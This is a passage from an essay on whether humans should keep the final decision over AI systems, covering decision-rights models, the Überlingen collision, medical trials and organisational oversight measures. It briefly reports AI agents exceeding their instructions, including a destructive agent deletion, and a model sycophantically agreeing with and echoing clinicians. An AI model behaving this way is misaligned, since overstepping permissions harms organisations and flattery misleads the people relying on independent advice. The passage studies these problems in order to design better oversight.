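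If Green is right, a person who makes the final decision in name only doesn't provide the benefits described in the four arguments. If an official can't change the outcome, holding her responsible for it makes her a scapegoat, and appealing to her is a waste of time. If she accepts a ranking without asking what went into it, she leaves the choice between values to whoever designed the ranking. She is also unlikely to notice when an agent has exceeded its instructions.

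Green would place responsibility for control more on institutions than on individual overseers. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for the decision in question and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval.

Public review would deal with some problems that no individual official can solve, such as an algorithm that should never have been involved in the decision. But it would not help Lucie if the bank's system worked well for most applicants and badly for her. She would still need somebody who could look at her case, so public review complements a real human decision but does not replace it.

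### What a real final decision needs

Aghion and Tirole's model can show when the right to decide is worth having. As before, E and e are the chances that the superior and the subordinate find out which project is best, and α is the fraction of her best possible profit, B, that the subordinate's favourite earns her. If she gave up her right to decide altogether, she could expect eαB. Subtracting this from what she can expect if she keeps the right, and leaving aside the cost of her own effort, gives the value of the right:

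EB + (1 − E)eαB − eαB = E(1 − eα)B.

This assumes that the subordinate works equally well either way. A human might lose motivation if his superior often overruled him, but that is less of a concern with an AI system.

The right to decide is worth only 0.2 × (1 − 0.81), or about 4% of B, to the surgeon who could work out the best course herself in one case out of five. It would be worth about 10% of B if she could do so in half of all cases, and nothing if she could never do so.

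The model also assumes that an informed superior acts on what she knows. A junior employee may not, for example because her manager complains whenever she disagrees with the system. If she acts on what she knows only a fraction q of the time, and otherwise goes along with the system, the value of her right to decide falls to

qE(1 − eα)B.

In the version where the surgeon can work out the best course in half of all cases, a q of 0.2 reduces the value from about 10% of B to about 2%. Because q and E multiply, a person adds little value if they understand the case but are afraid to refuse, or if they are willing to refuse but don't understand the case. A real final decision therefore has five requirements, of which three affect E and two affect q.

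- **Time.** Suppose a loan officer receives 120 applications in an eight-hour day and needs 20 minutes to examine one properly. She can examine 24, or a fifth of them. Green told the *Financial Times* that the people who review automated bans of Gmail accounts face the same problem, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).
- **Information.** She needs the facts behind a recommendation, and preferably some that the system did not select. It also matters when she gets them. Aghion and Tirole note that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished.
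- **Competence.** She must be able to judge this kind of case, and know what the system tends to get wrong. A good doctor may still not know that a system performs badly on scans from older machines.
- **Power to refuse.** Her refusal must stop the action, and somebody must be able to carry out an alternative. Adding more approvers can make this worse. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, subordinates gain real authority if several superiors have to agree before they can intervene.
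- **No penalty for refusing.** An employee who must write a page to reject a recommendation, but only has to click to accept it, has a reason to accept even when she has doubts. She should still answer for a careless refusal, just as she should for a careless acceptance.

These conditions give the human real authority, but they do not guarantee that she will decide better than the system. They are also expensive, because the bank would need five times as many loan officers to examine all 120 applications properly. It therefore makes sense to reserve real final decisions by a human for the cases that most need them.

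### When the automated instruction comes first

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, usually known as TCAS or ACAS, and pilots must follow its instructions even if an air traffic controller tells them to do something else. The system is much simpler than an AI agent, but this rule is hard to reconcile with the view that a human should always make the final decision.

TCAS exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will be at its closest. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the crew to traffic when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

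On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller on duty in Zurich was moving between two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and his telephones. The table is based on the reconstruction in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

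| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts the crew to traffic | TCAS alerts the crew to traffic | – |
| 43 | – | – | Tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: climb. The copilot points this out, but the commander replies that the controller "is guiding us down" | TCAS: descend. The crew does so | – |
| 29 | – | – | Repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
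| 19 | – | – | Tells the Tupolev that the other plane is on its right, although it is on the left |
| 13 | – | The crew reports that it is descending because of TCAS | Is busy at the other screen |
| 8 | TCAS: climb faster | – | – |

All 71 people on the two planes died. According to the FAA, the collision would not have happened if both crews had followed TCAS. But the Tupolev's crew had not broken their own rules. Their manual called the controller's instructions the most important tool and TCAS an additional one. The Boeing's operator had trained its pilots to put TCAS first. Seventeen months earlier, two airliners had nearly collided over Japan after a controller confused their flight numbers and one crew followed the controller instead of TCAS.

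After the crash, Russian officials told reporters that their pilots were expected to consider both instructions before deciding for themselves, according to the German broadcaster DW. This does not work well here, although it is how people often imagine a human final decision. The pilots have about half a minute, and the controller's radar is slower and less accurate than TCAS, as FlightGlobal reports. Seeing the other aircraft does not help much either, because it may not be the one that set off the advisory, as the European regulator EASA warns in *ACAS II* (2020).

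Coordination is another reason not to leave the decision to each crew. *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to governments from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, states in its training guidance that when both aircraft have the system, a pilot who ignores an advisory limits the options of the other aircraft's TCAS. The other crew is then less well protected than if the pilot's aircraft had carried no such system. So even a pilot with excellent judgement can put others at risk by following it instead of the advisory.

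ICAO had recommended following the advisory since 1997, but other documents were less clear. In March 2003, ICAO adopted stronger procedures, which took effect that November. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the current British version of a European regulation, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless this would endanger the aircraft. The automated instruction has priority only in this situation, and *ACAS Bulletin 22* reminds pilots that they must comply with the controller until TCAS issues a resolution advisory.

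Someone must still answer for what happens in this case. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, the pilot in command remains responsible for taking the action that will best avoid a collision. The controller, however, stops being responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre until the crew returns to the controller's instructions. It would be unfair to blame a pilot for following a faulty advisory, since the rule leaves her so little room to refuse. The manufacturer, the airline and the authorities that made the rule would have more to explain. After Überlingen, the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide accepted that it had not managed its training and safety properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

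The argument that people should be able to contest a decision applies only partly to TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Passengers cannot appeal against an advisory to climb, but people can contest the rule on following TCAS advisories. Investigators in Germany and Japan asked ICAO to strengthen that rule, and engineers later changed the software so that it could reverse an advisory in more situations.

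The argument from values hardly applies during the manoeuvre, because everyone on both planes wants to avoid a collision. Engineers and regulators made the difficult trade-offs beforehand, such as how many unnecessary alerts to accept in return for earlier warnings. They also decided that warnings about hitting the ground take priority over TCAS.

The worry about agents that exceed their instructions does not apply to TCAS either. It can only advise a crew how to climb or descend, and in this case the pilots fly the manoeuvre. Unlike many AI agents, it has no way to find passwords or use accounts.

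The people who wrote the rule largely made the final decision in advance. They decided whose instruction would prevail, in which situation and with what exception, although whether the Tupolev should climb still depended on the positions of the two planes. They were entitled to commit flight crews to this rule. They also came much closer than any pilot could to meeting the requirements for a real decision, because they had months to consider the rule, records of earlier incidents, expert advice and the freedom to reject it.

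Organisations can make similar decisions in advance about AI systems if they know what the systems may do. If a hospital's doctors decide that a pump must stop giving a sedative whenever a patient's breathing falls below a set rate, the decision to stop is theirs, even though no human is involved at the time. But if the hospital tells its nurses to do whatever a general-purpose AI agent recommends, nobody has considered most of the choices the nurses will carry out.

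## Whether a human final decision gives better results

A hospital could instead have a doctor accept or reject each of the agent's recommendations before anyone acts on it. The hospital would want someone to answer for the decision, and would probably also expect her to catch some of the agent's mistakes. But she may also reject good recommendations, so her final decisions make the results more accurate only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces.

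### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, and a doctor either accepts the answer or overrides it. The system is right with probability a. The doctor overrides its wrong answers with probability c and its right answers with probability w. Since there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one. The final answer is therefore right with probability

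a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c.

The first term covers the right answers that the doctor accepts, and the second covers the wrong answers that she corrects.

Suppose she overrides half of the wrong answers (c = 0.5) and one in twenty of the right ones (w = 0.05). If the system alone is right 90% of the time, she raises the accuracy to 90.5%, but if it is right 98% of the time, she lowers it to 94.1%. The table shows what she does, on average, in 1,000 cases.

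| Accuracy of the AI system alone | Wrong answers she corrects | Right answers she overturns | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 86% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 98% | 10 | 49 | 94.1% |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 95% |

She makes no difference to accuracy when her corrections and her new mistakes cancel out:

(1 − a)c = aw.

Solving for a gives a = c/(c + w), which is about 90.9% for this doctor. Any system more accurate than that would do better without her, even though she is ten times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. With the 98% system, she would have to be 49 times as likely just to break even, because that system gives 49 right answers for every wrong one. The accuracy argument for a human final decision weakens as systems improve, since people have fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to overturn.

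A doctor can improve on a system that is more accurate than she is, but only if she chooses well when to override it. If she ignored the system and was right 80% of the time, whether its answer was right or wrong, she would correct 80% of its errors but replace 20% of its correct answers with wrong ones. With a system that was also 80% accurate, these changes would cancel out, and her final decisions would be as accurate as the system's answers.

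In practice c and w change too. A doctor may override a system less often as she comes to trust it, which reduces w. But c could fall as well, because the system's remaining mistakes may be hard to notice, and someone who rarely sees a mistake may stop looking for them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which models how doctors combine an AI system's advice with their own judgement, reaches a similar result. When doctor and system have little information in common, the two together at first do better than either alone, but as the system improves, it eventually does better alone than with the doctor.

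The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight. With the 98% system, the doctor corrects 10 mistakes and introduces 49, so she still does more good than harm if each mistake she corrects is at least five times as serious as each one she introduces. This could well be true of a doctor whose overrides only lead to a second scan.

### What reviews of experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. To put very different tasks on one scale, the paper uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

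On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). If only the measured performance mattered, it would have been better to find out which was stronger and use only that one.

The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19). Only 34 of the 370 results concerned creation, so this gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that people can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and the person then usually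 made the final choice.

The results also depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better at the task. When the human alone beat the AI alone, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One experiment in the review used the same design for several tasks. An AI system was right 73% of the time at both detecting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. People alone judged 55% of the hotel reviews correctly, and 69% with the system's help, so they overturned more of its right answers than its wrong ones. They classified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with help, so they corrected at least 63% of the system's mistakes (0.17 ÷ 0.27). People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust someone else's answer. If so, a human final decision adds the most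 accuracy on tasks where people are still better than AI, and there are fewer of these every year.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find newer experiments with generative AI and extract their results, covering 420 papers by October 2026. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments because most did not test the AI by itself. Without the eight most unusual experiments, it shrinks to −0.20. The agents may also have misread some papers, although a model from a different company rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors.

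In these newer experiments, combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, but a calculation illustrates one way dividing the work could help. Suppose the 98% system marks 100 of its 1,000 answers as uncertain, including 15 of its 20 mistakes. If the doctor reviews only those 100, she corrects seven or eight mistakes and overturns about four right answers, so the final accuracy rises to 98.3%, compared with 94.1% when she reviewed everything.

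This depends on the doctor being as good at judging the uncertain cases as the other cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing them the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but where it was wrong and needed correcting, the gain was only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

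There is much less evidence on clinicians who work with language models. For their meta-analysis *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025 and could combine only two for diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the model helped. Combined scores for diagnosis and treatment rose by about five percentage points, again in two studies. Clinical notes improved in quality, but factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always outperform it.

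### Accepting too much and overriding too much

A human can lose accuracy by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones. Automation bias leads to the first mistake and lowers c. Overriding the AI too often leads to the second and raises w.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a case of automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that the researchers had invented but presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than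 those of a system in clinical use would be, so these figures overstate what would happen in a hospital.

A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the system missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The readers had no recommendation to override, and they seem to have taken the missing prompt as a sign that the image was normal.

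Neither mistake is unique to AI. In another experiment, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. Training may help, but physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. How an organisation presents a system can also matter, as with the managers who caught fewer errors when an "AI employee" had drafted a document.

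In a 2026 trial, kidney specialists and other doctors mostly made the opposite mistake (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*). The 97 participants diagnosed difficult written cases. One group worked alone, while the other gave its own answers, saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5, and could then revise. Doctors could list up to three diagnoses for a case, and the answer counted as correct if one of them was right.

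The doctors without AI were right in 37.2% of cases and those with it in 57.5%, but GPT-5 alone was right in 77.1%. In 178 cases, a doctor's first answer was wrong and the model's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected themselves in 85 of these and kept a wrong answer in the other 93. Wrong suggestions led doctors to abandon only one of the 69 answers that had been right at first.

Telling doctors to be more sceptical of AI, to reduce automation bias, could help the radiologists in the first study but would probably make the kidney doctors less accurate. Both groups would benefit from a better way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and researchers have tried to provide one in two trials.

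### Asking the AI before or after the doctor

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) followed up on this result in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reusing the cases to test whether a more structured exchange between doctor and model would help.

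Seventy American clinicians worked through up to six cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 that researchers had given special instructions. Twenty-seven of them saw the AI's diagnoses and proposed next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, and then received the AI's opinion. For both groups, the system could then write a synthesis that included points of agreement and disagreement between the clinician and the AI, and a critique of each diagnosis. The clinicians could discuss this synthesis with the system before submitting a final answer.

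The clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources alone. They scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone averaged 87%, although the paper's summary gives 90%, which is close to the median. Neither figure differs significantly from the clinicians' scores with AI.

The structured exchange seems to have removed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues found. Part of the reason may be that the clinicians were more used to AI, since only 8% had never tried generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. But even with a synthesis, their final decisions were no more accurate than the AI's own answers.

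The second opinion also made some answers worse. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. One clinician, who saw the AI's opinion first, noticed that it had mistakenly described a patient's temperature of 99.6°F as a fever. The AI immediately agreed that this was not technically a fever.

Such readiness to agree can be a weakness in a second opinion. Everett and colleagues told the model to ignore the clinician's answers when forming its own view, but in a sample of cases its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, and 3% when it answered first. A doctor may mistake her own ideas, repeated by an AI system, for independent confirmation. A hospital can avoid this by having the system record its opinion before it sees hers, even if she reads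 it afterwards.

### Telling doctors who is responsible

The other trial varied what doctors were told about responsibility. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed results from 96 of them. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, rated her confidence, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could revise her diagnosis if it differed from the advice. The physician made the final decision in every group.

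A statement at the start assigned responsibility either to the physician alone (full responsibility) or to both the physician and the AI's developers (equal responsibility). Under dynamic responsibility, the system reminded physicians of their accountability when they disagreed with the AI. A control group received the same advice without the statement or reminders.

Liu and Wu also measured the gap between confidence and accuracy. A physician who was 80% confident on average but right in 60% of cases would have a gap of 0.2.

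| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy, which counts against the idea that a doctor catches more mistakes simply because she will have to answer for them. Equal responsibility seems to have done harm. The fall in accuracy could be due to chance, but the increase in the confidence gap is very unlikely to be. Dynamic responsibility raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

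The equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses about as often as each other, and more often than the other two groups. So the dynamic group did not do better just by deferring to the AI more. Its members were presumably better at choosing when to defer, perhaps because the reminder made them look at the case again.

Each group had only 24 physicians, so another trial could easily find a smaller benefit. Nobody faced a real complaint or lawsuit, and Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. They also point out that people may start to ignore the reminders, as they do other frequent alerts. The trial compared groups of physicians with one another, so it does not show whether even the dynamic group did better than GPT-5.2 would have done alone.

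### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence from real patients comes from a trial of about 106,000 women in the Swedish breast-screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but the trial divided the work differently in the AI group, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

| Decision | Who or what made it |
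|---|---|
| How suspicious is the image? | The AI system, on a scale from 1 to 10 |
| Does one radiologist read it, or two? | A rule the researchers had written: one for scores below 10, two for a score of 10 |
| Which areas deserve a closer look? | The AI system marked them on images that scored 8 or more, and radiologists first read the image without the marks |
| Should the woman come back for tests? | The radiologists, who had instructions to recall the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false |
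| What happens in a difficult case? | Two radiologists could decide together at a meeting |

Radiologists therefore made the final decision about every woman, but the AI system's score determined how many of them looked at her images. If the system gave a score of 6 to images that showed a cancer, only one radiologist had a chance to notice it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the ordinary double-reading group. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. This difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the new arrangement was much worse. An earlier analysis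 by Lång and colleagues found that radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI group.

These results also show why a single accuracy figure can mislead. Only about 7 in 1,000 of the women had breast cancer, so a system that cleared everyone would be correct for about 99.3% of them and find no cancers. A radiologist who occasionally recalls a healthy woman may be less accurate by this measure but save lives by finding cancers.

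In *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026), Jessie Gommers says that the study does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every image. She is right. The trial supports a division of work in which software sorts the images and directs the radiologists' attention, and the radiologists decide whom to recall. It does not show that the radiologist's final decision was better than the AI system's would have been, because there was no group in which the system decided alone.

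### From written cases to working teams

Studies often leave out the comparison with AI alone. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a June 2026 review, 67 studies of diagnosis compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. In those 36, the researchers usually graded the AI's answers afterwards. Nobody had to rely on the answers, and the AI did not have to order a test or detect that it had been given the wrong patient's file.

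Written cases probably also make AI systems look better than they are, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and picked out the facts that matter. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies in which language models beat human clinicians in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. But many of the studies used models that are now out of date. Everett and colleagues tested GPT-4, and a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes for a doctor to catch.

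A Spanish experiment came a little closer to ordinary practice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with an AI assistant listening in, and in 62.3% without one. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. That looks like automation bias, but the difference could be due to chance. The doctors without AI had no reference works, which makes the assistant look more useful than it would in real consultations. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

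An hour of written cases also cannot show how doctors' skills change over several years. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may explain some of the fall. But if people lose skill this way, c will decline over time, and a doctor who improves the results today may not do so in five years.

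Most of these trials also tested clinicians one at a time, but an operating theatre has several people who might object. Suppose two doctors independently check each answer, and either can override it. Each catches half of the wrong answers (c = 0.5) and overturns 5% of the right ones (w = 0.05). Together, they catch 75% of wrong answers but overturn almost 10% of right ones. With the 90% system, final accuracy falls to 88.7%, which is worse than with one doctor or none.

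Real colleagues talk to each other, so they might do better than clinicians working alone. One doctor may talk another out of a mistaken override or point out something the other has missed. But colleagues might also do worse, because a nurse who would have questioned the system's answer on her own may keep quiet once a senior surgeon has accepted it. A trial in which each clinician works alone cannot detect this.

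## How organisations can keep AI contributions apart from human authority

A hospital can make it easier for a nurse to question an AI system's answer, for instance by asking everyone for a view before the senior surgeon gives hers. An organisation can also make clear which messages are an AI system's recommendations and which are a person's decisions. Many ways of doing this take little effort, such as changing an agent's name or adding a line to the minutes. But there is little evidence that they work, and each can become a formality while the AI system keeps real authority.

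### What designers and developers already do

In *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026) report on interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. The interviewers asked when people had used language models, when they had held back and who was responsible in each case. The interviewers did not introduce the words "tool" or "teammate", but the answers repeatedly reflected that distinction. People were comfortable with a model that made suggestions while they decided. They grew hesitant once it contributed to the reasoning behind a decision because, as one researcher put it, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore".

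The interviewees welcomed models as partners in exploratory work such as brainstorming, where a person would judge the ideas later. If a model suggests twenty names for a product and nineteen are bad, there is little harm. But if it ranks the faults that engineers should fix before a launch, somebody has to defend the ranking.

When it was unclear who would answer for errors, teams narrowed the model's task, added a review step or rearranged the work so that a person was visibly in control. If the model's role was still unclear, they often gave up on the model, even when they expected it to improve performance. One engineer said the breakthrough came from making the role clearer, not from making the model better.

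The interviews show how people justify their choices, but not whether those choices led to better products. People can also appear to control a model without actually controlling it. For example, an employee who approves fifty of its changes in an hour may not have understood any of them.

### Names and job titles

Before staff have seen any of an agent's work, its name or title suggests how closely they should supervise it. Fortune (2026) describes research in which people tended to think of an agent as a tool, an intern, a service provider, a teammate or an expert. Most managers would read an intern's first report line by line, but few would read an expert's that way.

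An organisation can avoid such associations by naming an agent after its task and adding what it may do. Heath Ledger, the imaginary finance agent, would become "Invoice matching: recommends payments, cannot release them". The description of what the agent may do matters more than the task name, because a title alone doesn't specify which decisions the agent can make.

The main evidence against human names and titles is the experiment in which managers caught fewer errors in the work of an "AI employee", but only where AI agents were already on the organisation chart. Better names also don't replace explaining the agents to staff. Kathy Gersch, who runs the consulting firm Kotter, told Smith (2026), in *Should you give your AI agent a name or the blame*, that organisations often hand agents to staff and leave them to find out what the agents can do. She thinks leaders should explain what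 each agent is for and what part employees will play.

People may also ignore the official name. Wood cites a report about a bomb-disposal soldier who tearfully brought a damaged robot to the repair shop and asked the staff to put "Scooby-Doo" back together, which was presumably not the robot's official name.

### A named owner with power over the system

The September 2026 expert panel from *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group recommended naming an accountable human for every decision. Many companies have not yet worked out how to do this. A survey by the same organisations found that 35% of companies were already exploring AI agents and another 44% planned to deploy them soon, but few had developed the management frameworks they would need (summarised in BCG, 2025).

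An owner can rarely check everything her agents do. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*, agents at the software company ServiceNow resolve more than 90% of its basic internal IT problems without human intervention. Suppose an owner's agents take 3,000 actions a day. At a minute each, checking them all would take 50 hours. If she instead checks 50 at random, and 2% of all actions are wrong, she will see at least one error on about 64% of days (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

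This is enough to notice a common fault within a few days, but it offers almost no protection against a single disastrous action such as the PocketOS deletion. To prevent that, the owner has to limit what the agents can reach, so she needs control over their permissions even more than time to inspect their work.

There seem to be no studies that compare companies with and without such owners. The measure can fail when a company gives someone the duty without the power, as it did with the loan officers who had to defend refusals they could not change. It can also fail when one person owns too many agents. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that AI agents are concentrating accountability in fewer employees. If one person owns forty agents in five departments, the company can name an owner for each agent but may have nobody who understands what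 most of them do. An owner also needs a deputy who can stop the agents while she is on holiday.

### Recording a judgement first

A reviewer can write down her own answer before she sees the AI system's. This gives the system less chance to influence her and lets the organisation see how she uses its advice, because her final decision alone doesn't show whether she already agreed with the system or gave in to it.

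Suppose a doctor answers 200 yes-or-no questions, disagrees with the system on 40 and switches to its answer on 30 of those. The hospital can later check how many of the switches were right. If 25 were, she is using the system well. If only 12 were, she would have done better to keep her original 30 answers.

It is less certain that recording a judgement first improves decisions. The order of the two opinions made little difference in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Answering early might even make people stubborn, which could be one reason the kidney doctors so often kept their wrong diagnoses.

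The measure fails if people write just anything to see the system's answer. A loan officer with four minutes for each application will soon type "probably fine" every time. It would be better to ask her for a real judgement on a few applications a day. In a team, everyone should record a view before anyone speaks. Otherwise a junior doctor may avoid copying the AI system but still copy the consultant.

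### Marking what came from AI

Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, argues that people should be able to see which of their colleagues' contributions come from AI. He adds that the difference between human and artificial communicators must be "crystal clear", because accountability depends on it. Herrmann based these principles on a review of earlier guidelines and did not test them. The experiment with hidden AI agents gives some reason for concern, but it did not test whether labels would have helped.

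If staff use AI for almost everything, people will learn very little from an "AI-generated" label. A note about what a person did with the material is more useful, such as "The agent drafted this. Priya checked the costs against the March invoices. Nobody has checked the legal summary." This shows colleagues where mistakes are most likely to remain.

Minutes need particular care because people later treat them as evidence of what the team decided. *Working with AI in the room*, a Learning for Sustainability post for people who run meetings and workshops, warns that AI summaries look tidy and authoritative but easily understate disagreement. It says participants frequently feel that such summaries misrepresent them, and recommends presenting a summary as a starting point and inviting people to correct it.

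Suppose the minutes of a meeting state that "the team agreed to postpone the launch", when two engineers objected and the project manager overruled them. Unless someone corrects the minutes, the record will omit the engineers' reasons and the name of the person who decided. A better template would have separate entries for what the AI system recommended, who objected and why, and who made the decision. A person should approve the completed minutes, because otherwise the system that writes them could in effect determine what the team decided.

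### Stating the decision aloud

"The system has flagged this supplier" is a report, and a team that hears it may not know whether anyone has made a decision. "I've decided to reject this supplier because its insurance has lapsed" commits the team and identifies the person who will answer for the choice. It also gives colleagues a reason they can dispute before anyone acts, for instance if one of them knows that the supplier renewed its insurance yesterday.

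Nobody seems to have tested whether stating decisions aloud makes them better. The closest evidence is the trial by Liu and Wu, in which reminding doctors of their accountability when they disagreed with the AI seemed to help more than a statement at the start. Asking for a spoken decision when people and the system disagree may therefore be more useful than declaring who is in charge at the start of every meeting.

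The speaker may read out the system's reasons as her own. Colleagues can check for this by asking what would have changed her mind. Someone who has thought about the supplier might say that proof of new insurance would have been enough, while someone who is only announcing the system's choice will probably struggle to answer. Asking this about every routine order would waste a lot of time, so a team should save it for decisions that are serious or hard to undo.

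### Rules for cancelling an agent's promises

If an AI agent promises to do something for one employee, another employee should not be able to cancel that promise without the first employee's agreement. A short policy stating this rule, sometimes combined with a ledger, helped in Wei and colleagues' scripted episodes, but real organisations have complications that the episodes left out.

The policy should state who inherits a person's requests to an agent when that person leaves, which would usually be whoever takes over their work. Suppose Alice asks an agent to send a client a report every month and then resigns without naming anyone else. No one has standing to stop the reports, and the agent may go on sending them for years.

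People other than the requester also need to be able to stop the agent in an emergency. If Bob notices that the next report contains another client's bank details, he must be able to stop it at once, even though Alice asked for it. This should pause the report, without cancelling the promise behind it, until Alice or whoever has taken over from her decides what to do. Allowing only the requester to stop a task would make the agent less safe, while allowing others to cancel it outright in an emergency would let anybody cancel anything by calling it an emergency.

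### Limits on passing review to someone else

The "AI employee" label made some managers more likely to ask for another review, which helps only if both reviewers check carefully. If two independent reviewers each catch half of the errors, together they catch 75%. But if each relies on the other and catches only a quarter, together they catch about 44% (1 − 0.75²), less than the 50% one careful reviewer would catch alone.

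An organisation can reduce this risk with a rule that anyone passing on work must write down what they have checked, what they haven't, and why they can't decide. The next person has to decide or send the work back to the agent's owner, so it can't circulate indefinitely. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule. If it is too strict, people will approve things they don't understand to avoid the nuisance of asking for help.

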